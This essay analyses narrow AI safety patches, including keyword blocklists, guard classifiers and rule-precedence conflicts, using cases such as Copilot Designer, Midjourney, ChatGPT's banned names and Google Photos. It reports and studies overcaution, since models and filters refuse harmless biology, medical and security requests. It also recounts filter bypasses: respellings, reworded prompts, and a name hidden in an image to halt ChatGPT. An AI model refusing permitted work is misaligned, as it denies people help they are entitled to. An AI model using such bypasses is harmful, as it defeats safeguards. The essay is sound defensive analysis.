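In March 2024, Microsoft blocked several terms in Copilot Designer, an image generator that runs on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had tested the product in his spare time. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that he found violent and sexual images, including violent scenes related to abortion rights, and asked the company in December 2023 to withdraw the product, which it did not do. In March, the broadcaster CNBC published his findings, and he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

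Within days, Microsoft blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff (2024) confirmed that the product refused these terms, but found that it could still produce questionable images from other prompts. According to Neowin, CNBC entered "car accident" after Microsoft blocked the terms and got images of bodies with mutated faces, and it could still place Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* in front of wrecked buildings.

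The generator responded to "pro choice" with violent images the user hadn't asked for. "Car accident" is arguably another case of the same failure, but it isn't a rewording of "pro choice", so better spelling correction or looser matching would not have caught it. Microsoft would have had to change the generator or check the finished images.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* also lists the misspelt variation "pro choce" as a blocked term. Microsoft may have added it to catch typing errors, which would mean the company had looked a little beyond the reported words. Or a tester may have made the typing error and Microsoft copied it into the list. Microsoft told CNBC only that it was "putting additional controls in place", which fits either explanation.

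The same update included a broader repair. Users who asked for pictures of teenagers or children with assault rifles in a violent context got a reply that such an image was against the product's ethical principles. Users who entered the blocked terms saw a notice that the system had automatically flagged the prompt. The different messages suggest that Microsoft blocked keywords for only some of the failures and used a rule about the image's subject for others.

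Microsoft had already run into the limits of word blocks in November 2023, when users of the same image generator, then part of Bing, made pictures with Disney's logo. OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) classifies the episode as an AI incident and term blocking as a mitigation. The rules changed several times while 404 Media was writing about them. Bing rejected the word "Disney" at one point, and at another accepted it but drew the logo inaccurately. A reporter got images by describing the studio without naming it.

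### Mindgard's altered prompt

In June 2026, the BBC reported on work by Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems. Its researcher Jim Nightingale had slightly changed an instruction that was already circulating widely, and ChatGPT responded with gory and sexualised images. According to TechCentral.ie, Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was most alarmed that the instruction had not asked for such content.

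IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images* reports that Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated reply. Mindgard's researchers believe that OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but minor changes were enough to get past the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against "this type of prompt". The researchers said that further small changes still produced concerning material.

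This is weaker evidence than a benchmark. Mindgard inferred the first block from how ChatGPT behaved, and OpenAI's published statement doesn't confirm it. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it benefits from attention to such findings. It is unclear how many changes the researchers tried before one worked, so the filter might stop 95 of 100 variants or only 5.

Still, one would expect this sequence from an overfitted patch, given the kind of prompt involved. Garraghan described it as "perfectly innocent-looking", so a rule about the user's words can match little in it except the exact phrasing, and a detector for strange-looking text might not flag it at all. The harm appears in the image, so a classifier that checks finished images would have the same gore to detect however the user phrased the request. Its performance should therefore drop less when the wording changes.

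### When most people copy a published prompt

Narrow patches can still be worth making. Many people who misuse a chatbot are not researchers and may simply paste a prompt they found online. If most misuse takes this form, a rule against that one prompt prevents most of the harm, even though it would do badly on a benchmark of variants.

Let *q* be the share of harmful attempts that copy the published prompt, and suppose the rule stops all of these and a share *u* of the others. Some people will reword the prompt after the rule stops them. If a share *m* of them succeed, the rule permanently stops this share of attempts:

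> (*q* + (1 − *q*) · *u*) · (1 − *m*)

If 80% of attempts are copies and the rule stops a tenth of the rest, it stops 82% at first. If one in ten of the people it stops then finds a wording that works, it stops 74% in the long run. If half of them do, it stops 41%. The rule's effect therefore depends on both how many people copy and how easily they can adapt. A rule that stops 41% of attempts may still be worth having for a few days if it blocks almost no harmless requests.

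An operator can estimate both quantities from its records. To estimate *q*, it can sample harmful answers from before the rule went live and check how many came from near-copies of the published prompt. It should find these by looking at the answers, because a search for the prompt's wording would return only copies and overestimate *q*. To estimate *m*, it can follow the accounts that the rule blocked and count how many get a harmful answer with another wording. This count misses people who switch accounts, so the true figure is likely higher.

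Public evidence on these numbers is thin. The Mindgard case confirms that prompts circulate widely, but also that people alter them. Peng and colleagues expect rapid repairs to work better if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use strategies similar to those of malicious users, because the operator then hears about an attack before much harm occurs. They did not measure whether these conditions hold, and they call for research into how misuse happens in practice.

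Defenders can also use published attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that regularly searches a preprint server for new jailbreak papers and stores the attack methods it finds. An operator could search public forums in the same way and block a prompt before its own users copy it.

The value of a narrow patch also depends on how much harm the remaining attempts can do. Peng and colleagues consider rapid repair more suitable when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers and the operator has time to interrupt. If a thousand curious users paste a prompt that produces gory pictures, stopping 800 of them removes most of the harm. But when one answer could help somebody build a weapon, the main concern is an attacker who will spend an evening rewording the prompt, and a rule against the published version will hardly slow them down.

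## How a patch blocks harmless inputs that resemble the failure

A rule broad enough to catch many wordings of a dangerous request usually blocks some harmless requests too. The rule checks only for a listed word, and harmless requests can contain the same word.

Messages that resemble a reported failure in wording or topic may be harmful or harmless. A keyword block stops both kinds if they contain a listed term, regardless of the sender's intent.

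### Three causes of wrong blocks

The best-known cause is a listed term inside a longer, harmless word. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. In 1996 the profanity filter at AOL, an internet provider, stopped residents of the town from opening accounts. Whole-word matching prevents nearly all of these errors, but they return if the filter deletes spaces to catch spaced-out spellings.

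Whole-word matching doesn't prevent false blocks when a term has several meanings. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", and *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives "how to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. The rest of each sentence makes the meaning clear, so blocking a longer phrase or using a classifier that scores the whole sentence can avoid many of these errors.

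Sometimes the word has the meaning the rule's author intended, but the user's purpose is harmless. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) give the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?" in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. A persistence mechanism lets malware survive a restart. A malware writer might ask this question, and so might an administrator who has to remove the malware. No choice of term or match type can distinguish the two, and a classifier can do so only if the conversation reveals the user's purpose.

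*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data for cases where the text reveals the purpose. This data matches harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic that use the same sensitive vocabulary, including 1,260 keyword pairs about violence. A classifier trained on such pairs can't succeed by learning the words alone. The pairs can't improve a keyword list, because both texts in a pair contain the keyword.

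### The same question with a different result

Suppose the invented chat service blocks the phrase "shoot someone". A photographer who asks "How do I shoot someone against a bright window?" gets no answer. The service would allow "How do I photograph someone against a bright window?" and "I have someone to shoot against a bright window. How?", although both ask the same thing. The photographer can't predict which version will work, because the difference in wording is unrelated to what they want to know.

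Trained filters can be just as erratic. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to resist instructions that an attacker has planted in a text. The researchers put two harmless exam questions into each prompt. On one set of general-knowledge questions, a Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, the model refused 0.5% and 4%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to treat the later part of a prompt as suspicious.

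### Midjourney's banned anatomy words

The image generator Midjourney once used a list of banned words to keep its pictures roughly PG-13. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, asked it for a fun picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ, and Midjourney rejected the prompt. She sent her findings to MIT Technology Review, which reported them in 2023. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) recounts that the list included "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and "uterine", but that "liver" and "kidney" were allowed. The Intercept's reporter found that "speculum" was also banned but "stethoscope" wasn't.

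The block was easy to get around. Rockwell replaced "gynecological exam" with the British spelling, "gynaecological", and received images with nudity and injuries unrelated to medical treatment. The reporter wrote "pregnancy termination" instead of "abortion" and got a sexualised horror picture of a teenage girl.

These pictures also explain why Midjourney might have wanted the block. The model sometimes produced gore or nudity in response to a harmless medical prompt, so some of the rejected prompts would have led to images that broke the rules. A list that checks only the prompt can't separate those from the prompts that would have produced an acceptable image of a placenta. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that locking down prompts is the cheapest and quickest repair and that it causes large numbers of both false positives and false negatives.

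Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said in April 2023 that he was testing algorithms that would not rely on banned words. The company dropped the banned-word system around May. The anatomy block ended within a few months of the first press report, but it is unclear how long it had been in place before that.

### The names that ended ChatGPT conversations

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same behaviour with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The chatbot printed an error message and ended the chat, even if the name came up in a conversation about something else. Zittrain, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, compared the effect to Windows' "blue screen of death" in The Atlantic (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

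The original failure was probably defamation. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. Hood threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first ran into a block on his name a few months later. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. OpenAI did not explain the list, so the link to defamation complaints is an inference, though Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* also describes the blocks as a way to avoid "nuisance threats".

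If this is right, OpenAI tried to stop false statements about a few people by blocking every statement that contained their names. This reliably prevents the false statements, since ChatGPT can't accuse Brian Hood of bribery without naming him, but it also prevents ChatGPT from reporting that he was a whistleblower. The block also affects other people with the same names. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't use ChatGPT to sort the class list.

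The block also let outsiders stop ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could likewise keep ChatGPT from reading a page by putting one of the names on it.

OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block by December 3, a week after the first posts on Reddit. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still triggered the error then. The block on Brian Hood's name was about a year and a half old by that time.

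### Google Photos and its missing gorillas

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas", an old racist insult. Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. In a 2018 WIRED report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Google confirmed that it was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

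Five years later, reporters for The New York Times tested the app again with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). Google Photos found cats and kangaroos. Eight years after the emergency repair, it still found no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. The only primates it found were lemurs.

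The Google Photos rule hides the system's "gorilla" label even when the label is correct. Someone who searches for gorillas in their zoo photos gets no results and no explanation. Google's spokesman defended the block, saying that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, made the same comparison, reasoning that few people need to find a gorilla and that another such mistake would do serious damage.

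That is a strong argument, and this case is probably the best of the three for the patch's makers. But Mitchell supported removing the label "at least for a while". Two former employees told The New York Times that the original cause was too few photos of Black people in the training data, which Google could correct. Vicente Ordóñez, a professor at Rice University, suspected that by 2023 Google and Apple could already tell primates from people but didn't want to risk another error.

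### How often guard models make these errors

Researchers built XSTest and OR-Bench because ordinary test sets contain few harmless messages that look harmful. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 harmless prompts, including the question about killing a Python process. OR-Bench, from the same year, is a much larger collection that language models generated.

Recent guard models do well on XSTest, a small public benchmark from 2024. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports 4.0% for a later guard. The harmless set has 250 prompts, so the guards differ by only two errors, 12 versus 10. Both guards were tested by their own developers, and XSTest no longer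 distinguishes good guards very well.

Results on OR-Bench vary widely. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard blocked 22 of 1,000 prompts, or 2.2%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with an 8-billion-parameter guard in front of it left 35% of 400 sampled prompts unanswered. Without a guard, the model itself refused 16%, so the guard removed about 23% of the answers the model would have given, roughly ten times Llama Guard's rate. Results from the same benchmark are hard to interpret without knowing the guard, the sample and the definition of an error.

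The same study also tested a prompt that primes the model to refuse, and the model left 86% of the OR-Bench sample unanswered. A stern reminder in the system's instructions is easy to write, but it can evidently block far more harmless inputs than a separate guard does.

These rates don't apply to live traffic, because the prompts in both benchmarks are designed to look harmful and most messages to a chatbot don't look that way. The benchmarks are useful for comparing guards and for finding the kinds of harmless message that a guard misclassifies.

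Another benchmark, NotInject, deals with words that attackers use when they plant instructions. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced it after two guard models flagged a harmless sentence because it contained "ignore", a common word in such attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) has newer results. Every prompt is harmless, so every flag is an error:

| Guard model | Flagged with one trigger word | Flagged with three trigger words |
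|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard (the paper's own) | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers 113 prompts, so Granite went from 2 errors to 12, and Llama Guard 4 went from none to 3. The prompts with three trigger words may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Defences inside the model can be much worse. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with StruQ refused about 70% of 61 harmless texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" or "bypass". One of them explained how "to ignore whitespace differences in git diff", a routine setting in a programming tool. Another defence, whose training examples included harmless security documents, allowed "override timeout settings" but refused advice on how to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". It had learned to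 refuse harmless text because of a combination of words rather than a single word.

### Whose text a blocklist removes

An average error rate can hide the fact that some people get most of the errors. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021), one of the best-known studies of this problem, examined C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. C4 is a cleaned version of an April 2019 web archive. C4's makers had removed every document that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

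The list used words as a proxy for pornography and abuse, but sex educators, sex workers, and queer people writing about their lives use the same words. A person outside these groups might never notice the list. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites the study as evidence that such blocklists suppress non-pornographic text by all three groups, along with harmless mentions of body parts and identities.

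A rule that removes any document containing a listed word is more likely to remove a long harmless document than a short one. If a listed word turns up by chance once in every 20,000 words of harmless prose, a page of 500 words has a 2.5% chance of removal, and a book of 50,000 words has a 92% chance. The same problem arises when an operator applies a keyword block to uploaded files, so a lawyer or doctor who works with long files will be wrongly blocked far more often than someone who asks short questions.

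A keyword block in a chatbot works by the same mechanism as C4's list, though its effect may differ in size because it refuses someone an answer rather than removing text from training data. Midjourney's list likewise mostly affected people interested in reproductive health. Replacing a word list with a guard model doesn't automatically solve this problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compared a word list from the stock-photo company Shutterstock with several guard models and found agreement of about 0.5 with two of them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement surely comes from text that really is harmful.

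### The complaints about Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

In April 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complained that its filter stopped ordinary work. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, lists blocks on software conversations, structural biology, cybersecurity course material and prompts in Russian. The users blamed an update to the classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy. Over 30 reports about Claude Code appeared on the software site GitHub that month, a sharp increase on earlier months, but we can't calculate an error rate without the number of requests.

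One complaint was about a failed override. Anthropic had agreed to correct the classifier's error for some customers by approving an exemption for their cybersecurity work, but the filter did not recognise the exemption when they used the API.

The complaints about Fable 5 were more striking because the questions were simple. NDTV Profit (2026) collected examples from the days after the model's return on July 1, including questions about mitochondria, open problems in cancer research and how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. In June, "What is protein?" had triggered a fallback, but Understanding AI got a normal answer to the same question within days.

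Anthropic describes the safeguards as trained classifiers with a deliberately wide safety margin, and the notice that users saw called them "intentionally broad right now". The examples fit this description better than they fit a list of blocked words that included "protein" and "mitochondria". Hardly anyone would put "caterpillar" on a list of dangerous words, but a classifier trained to divert almost all biology would easily catch the caterpillar question. The later normal answer about protein doesn't settle whether Anthropic used a list or a classifier, since it could have deleted a word from one or adjusted the other.

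The cause of a mistaken block affects how long it takes to fix, though it makes no difference to the person asking. An operator can delete a blocked keyword in minutes, while Anthropic needed several weeks to retrain its biology classifier for the August update.

### How to tell a keyword rule from a classifier

An outsider sees only the disposition, not the score, the threshold or the list of rules. They may not be able to tell whether a block came from a keyword rule, because a classifier that relies heavily on one word can produce the same blocks. Asking the chatbot doesn't help either. When The Independent asked ChatGPT about "David Mayer", it suggested "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets", although OpenAI attributed the problem to a tool's mistake.

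Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers, and examined how three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, responded. The models refused 30.5% of the prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. These refusals resulted from the models' training, although the pattern resembles that of a keyword block. A keyword block would have stopped every prompt with a listed word, whereas the models answered about 70% of them. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of the prompts contained any of the words and that nearly nine out of ten refusals were of prompts without them.

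The researchers also tried to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Predictors that used the suspicious words and any claims of authorization scored 0.572, while predictors that used embeddings of the prompts scored 0.827. The gap supports the view that the models react to content close to an attack, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the suspicious words were in only 5% of prompts and so couldn't predict much about the rest.

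Li and colleagues made two copies of a harmless prompt, adding a trigger word such as "sudo" (a command that grants administrator rights) to one and a random technical term of similar length to the other. A single trigger word increased false refusals by as much as 50%, while the random terms had no such effect. This shows that the word itself matters, but not whether a keyword rule or a classifier caused the refusals, because both would react to the added word.

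Further changes to the prompt can separate them:

| What the tester sends | Result under a keyword block | Result under a classifier that leans on the word |
|---|---|---|
| The word in 60 varied harmless sentences | 60 blocks | Blocks for some sentences |
| The same sentences with a synonym | No blocks | Fewer blocks, often not zero |
| The same sentences with more context | 60 blocks | More or fewer blocks than before |

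The 60 sentences should be as different as possible, for example a spelling question, a line from a recipe and a film title. If the classifier allows even one, that is good evidence against a simple keyword block. If it blocks all 60, either the operator has a rule or the classifier behaves almost exactly like one.

The added context can change a classifier's result in an unexpected direction. In the competition data, prompts in which students mentioned their defensive role were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed these mentions, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The test depends only on whether the rate changes, because a keyword block ignores everything except its term.

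A tester has to start a new conversation for each prompt and repeat the prompt several times, because models sometimes refuse at random. The tester should send all the prompts on the same day, before the operator changes anything. Testing through another route can also help. Ars Technica reported that the blocked names had no effect in OpenAI's API, which suggests that the rule was part of the ChatGPT product rather than the model. 404 Media reported that the reversed text "reyam divad" also ended the chat, which suggests a check on the output, since only the answer would have contained the name in its normal order.

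Even a careful test can fail if several filters work together. For example, a keyword rule that applies only to biology questions would let a blocked word pass in a recipe, so a tester could mistake the rule for a classifier. The operator can check which rule fired, if its system records this.

### When wrong blocks are an acceptable price

People who defend broad filters can point out that wrongly flagging a harmless question does far less damage than missing a dangerous one. A student who gets a weaker model's answer about mitochondria loses very little, while someone who gets help with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. This is a good reason for a wide margin while a better classifier is in training.

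Whether a filter is worth the harmless requests it blocks depends on how likely a catastrophe is as well as how large it would be. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, and one in ten million of the harmful requests would have led to an attack that killed 10,000 people. Each harmful request it stops then saves 0.001 lives on average. At $10 million per life, which is about the value US agencies use, that is worth $10,000, or $1 for each harmless request blocked. That may well justify a moment's annoyance, but not an hour of lost research. If the chance of an attack is ten times lower, the benefit falls to 10 cents per harmless request, and nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten.

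The calculation also assumes that the filter stops the harmful request, but a British spelling got past Midjourney's list. High stakes make a rule more valuable if it works, but not if it mainly stops people who weren't trying to get around it.

In cybersecurity, a block may stop people who are trying to prevent harm. The models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing a computer's weak points, and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis. Attackers can switch to a model without safeguards, while a company's defenders often have to use the approved one. A person who is refused can rephrase the question, but an automated defence program may fail at that step and leave the system exposed. The study used students and older models, so its percentages are weak evidence about current products, but an operator who treats such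 a block as a minor inconvenience underestimates the harm it can do.

The defence also weakens with time, because it justifies a crude block only while nobody has a better filter, and the operator decides how hard to look for one. Anthropic replaced its launch filter for biology within two months, under pressure from paying customers who could see the fallback notices. Google Photos users saw only an empty search result, and the block was still in place after eight years.

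## How rules conflict with each other and with the classifier

When a keyword block stops harmless messages, a common fix is to add a second rule that makes an exception. The two rules can then conflict by matching the same message but assigning it different dispositions. For example, suppose a chat service blocks "shoot" but allows everything from film companies. The rules conflict when a film company asks, "When do we shoot the harbour scene?"

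An override exists to replace the classifier's decision, so by definition it wins when the two disagree. The definition doesn't determine which override wins when several match, so the operator has to choose an order of precedence.

### Settling a conflict

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is an industry standard for writing rules about who may open which file or record. Each rule has one of two effects, Permit or Deny. The author of a policy also picks a combining algorithm, a procedure that turns the results of several rules into one decision. Three of the usual ways to settle a conflict are standard XACML algorithms:

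| Method | Name in XACML | Which rule wins | Main weakness in a safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block wins | Deny-overrides | Any matching block | An allow rule can't make an exception to a block |
| Allow wins | Permit-overrides | Any matching allow | One loose allow rule cancels every block it overlaps |
| First match wins | First-applicable | The matching rule highest in the list | The result depends on where each author inserted a rule |
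| Most specific wins | None | The matching rule with the narrowest condition | Often neither condition is narrower than the other |

Many people expect the most specific rule to win, because everyday exceptions work that way. A program can do this only if it can tell which rule's condition is narrower. A rule for messages containing "photo shoot" is narrower than one for messages containing "shoot", but a rule for messages sent by a film company is neither narrower nor broader than the rule for "shoot".

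XACML also has an only-one-applicable algorithm, which works on whole policies rather than single rules. If more than one policy applies, it returns "Indeterminate" instead of Permit or Deny. An operator could copy this idea by sending every message with a conflict to a human, at least while a new rule is on trial.

A filter has more dispositions than XACML has effects, so its operator must also decide when review and fallback take precedence. One option is to rank dispositions by strictness and apply the strictest. Temporal's sample program works this way because its fixed rules can only make a verdict stricter.

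The combining method also determines what happens when a rule hits an error. Suppose one rule permits a message, but a blocking rule can't look up the sender's account because the database is down. Deny-overrides returns Indeterminate rather than Permit. A related algorithm, permit-unless-deny, returns Permit because the blocking rule never returned Deny. A filter that allows everything it doesn't explicitly block will also allow the message, unless its programmers handle errors separately.

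Lakera's filter always applies allow entries first, then deny entries, then the detectors, so a text that matches both lists passes. The risk is limited because an allow entry must match nearly the whole text, which usually makes it the most specific rule. This order lets customers use the allow list to correct a deny entry that is too broad.

Letting allow entries override deny entries causes trouble when the allow entry is the mistake. Suppose a company allows an automated prompt and later discovers that one sentence in it leads the model to reveal customer data. A deny entry for that sentence has no effect on the prompt until someone deletes the allow entry. An engineer may add the deny entry, see it in the list and assume the problem is solved.

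### Three rules and a film company

Suppose the invented service has these rules:

- **R1**: block messages that contain "shoot".
- **R2**: allow messages from film-production accounts.
- **R3**: send messages that name a real person to human review.

A film-production account sends three messages. Message (a) asks when to shoot a scene, (b) threatens to shoot a named person, and (c) asks how to shoot a named actor from the left.

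| Message | Rules that match | Correct disposition | Allow wins | Block wins | First match in the order R3, R1, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Scene | R1, R2 | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| (b) Threat | R1, R2, R3 | Block | Allow | Block | Review |
| (c) Actor | R1, R2, R3 | Allow | Allow | Block | Review |

Giving allow rules priority lets the threat through, while giving block rules priority stops two harmless questions. Applying the first matching rule sends the threat to a reviewer, who can stop it, but blocks the question about the scene because R1 comes before R2.

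Three rules can be ordered in six ways. Any order that starts with R1 blocks all three messages, and any order that starts with R2 allows all three. The best order is R3, R2, R1, which allows the question about the scene but sends both the threat and the request about the actor to review, without distinguishing between them.

No other precedence could do so either. Write *M*(*x*) for the set of rules that match a message *x*, and *P* for any fixed method of choosing a disposition from that set:

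> disposition of *x* = *P*(*M*(*x*))

The threat and the request about the actor match the same rules, {R1, R2, R3}, so *P* must return the same disposition for both. If a team has reordered the rules several times and at least one case is wrong each time, it should check whether a harmful and a harmless message match exactly the same rules, and stop reordering if they do.

Telling the threat apart from the request about the actor takes information that the rules don't yet use. A human reviewer can get it by reading the message, and the classifier's score may also provide it. Suppose the classifier gives the threat 0.97 and the request 0.62, with a threshold of 0.5. On its own it would block both. If the operator exempts film accounts from R1 and R3 and narrows R2 to "allow messages from film-production accounts that score below 0.9", the classifier blocks the threat and R2 allows the request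 without a reviewer. But R2 now depends on the exact scores of one version of the classifier.

### Anomalies in firewall rules

Network firewalls have a similar problem. A firewall reads each packet of data that enters or leaves a network and accepts or denies it according to a list of rules. Most firewalls let the first match win, according to *Misconfiguration Management* (2019), which warns that this method introduces errors of its own. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, classify these errors, which they call anomalies. Each has a counterpart in a safety filter that uses first match:

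| Anomaly | Meaning | Example in a safety filter | Rating for firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | An earlier rule with a different action matches everything that a later rule matches | Block "shoot", then allow "photo shoot": the allow rule never acts | Error |
| Generalisation | A later rule with a different action matches everything that an earlier rule matches, and more | Allow "photo shoot", then block "shoot" | Warning |
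| Correlation | Two rules with different actions each match some of the other's messages | Block "shoot"; allow film-production accounts | Warning |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule changes nothing, because another rule does the same to the same messages | Block "shoot", then block "shoot someone" | Error |

The same two rules can produce shadowing or generalisation, depending on their order. Generalisation, with the narrow rule above the broad one, is the usual way to write an exception, so Al-Shaer and colleagues rate it only as a warning. Shadowing is an error because whoever wrote the later rule evidently wanted it to do something. In a safety filter, a shadowed allow rule leaves a false positive in place, and a shadowed block rule leaves a violation unblocked.

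Correlation is the hardest conflict to judge because neither rule contains the other. For example, a film company's message about shooting matches both R1 and R2, so the result depends on their order, and neither rule's author specified what should happen to such messages. Somebody has to decide what the policy requires for the overlap and, ideally, write a separate rule for it.

The firewall researchers call redundancy an error because each extra rule slows the firewall down, though they concede that administrators sometimes prefer it. Speed matters little for a keyword list, and a redundant block can be useful. If the team deletes "shoot" because it blocks too many photographers, "shoot someone" remains and still stops some threats. A block that looks redundant may also matter because of a rule between it and the broader block. If the rules first block "shoot someone", then allow film accounts,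 then block "shoot", deleting the first rule would release messages from film accounts that contain "shoot someone".

Al-Shaer and colleagues wrote a program, the Firewall Policy Advisor, that finds these anomalies. It compares the fields of two rules, such as the sender's address and the type of traffic, and checks whether one range contains the other. A similar program can prove that every message with "shoot someone" also contains "shoot", but it can't prove anything about a condition like "the message is about biology", which a model judges. For such conditions, an operator has to run both rules on recorded traffic and look for messages that match both. Finding none doesn't rule out an overlap in later traffic.

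Another difference is what happens when no rule matches. The firewall study assumes that the firewall denies the packet. OASIS also recommends denial as the default for access rules. It warns that the same web address can be written in several ways, so a rule that misses one may grant access by accident. People can also reword a request to a chatbot in many ways, but a general chatbot can't block every request that no rule matches, so it falls back on the classifier, whose result is much less certain than a denial.

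### What a deletion can release

A list of keyword blocks is easy to change safely, because adding a block can only stop more messages and deleting one can only stop fewer. When a list has several dispositions, adding or deleting a rule can have either effect.

R3 shows why. When the team adds it at the top of the list, the filter becomes stricter for some messages and looser for others. Some messages that the classifier would have allowed now go to review, and so do some that R1 would have blocked, which a reviewer may release. Deleting R3 is just as unpredictable, because the result depends on the order of the other two rules. If R1 comes before R2, deleting R3 moves the film company's question about its actor from review to block. If R2 comes before R1, both that question and the threat move from review to allow.

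Deleting a patch restores the classifier's decision only if no other override matches the same messages. Suppose that 100 of the service's 400 daily messages with "shoot" come from film accounts and name no real person, and that one of those 100 is a violation the classifier would catch. While R1 ranks above R2, it blocks all 100. The team deletes R1 to stop blocking photographers and expects the classifier to decide instead. It does for most customers, but R2 now applies to the film accounts and allows all 100 messages, including the violation.

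R2 may have had no effect on these messages for a year, so nobody has seen what it does to them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) mentions that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code in its system behaved unexpectedly. A chatbot filter can release harmful answers just as suddenly.

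An operator can restore some predictability by grouping rules by disposition, such as all block rules first, then all allow rules, then the classifier. The order within each group then no longer matters. A new block rule can only block more messages, and a new allow rule can release only messages that no block rule matches. However, an allow rule can no longer correct a keyword block, so the rule's author has to write the exception into the block itself, as in "block 'shoot' unless the message comes from a film-production account".

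OASIS advises care with such exceptions, because the groups they refer to can change. In its example, everyone in an engineering department may edit the software except secretaries. The department then merges with another whose secretaries are called "administrative assistants", and they can edit the software too. If the invented service introduced a separate account type for television companies, the exception for film companies would not cover them. The blocked television companies could complain, whereas the administrative assistants would have had no reason to report their extra access.

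Services that need both firm bans and exceptions can use two groups of blocks. Blocks on leaked passwords and on terms covered by a legal order go at the top, where no allow rule can override them. Allow rules come next, followed by ordinary keyword blocks and then the classifier. Review rules also need a fixed place. If they come directly below the firm bans, a reviewer sees the threat from the film account before R2 can release it.

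### An old override on a new classifier

The narrowed R2, which allows messages from film accounts if they score below 0.9, worked well with the old classifier. Suppose the operator now retrains the classifier, and the new version is better. It scores the request about the actor at 0.20, so it no longer needs an exception for it, and scores the threat at 0.86. Leaving the other rules aside, the filter does this:

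| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the threat | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Score of the request about the actor | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Classifier alone, threshold 0.5 | Blocks both | Blocks only the threat |
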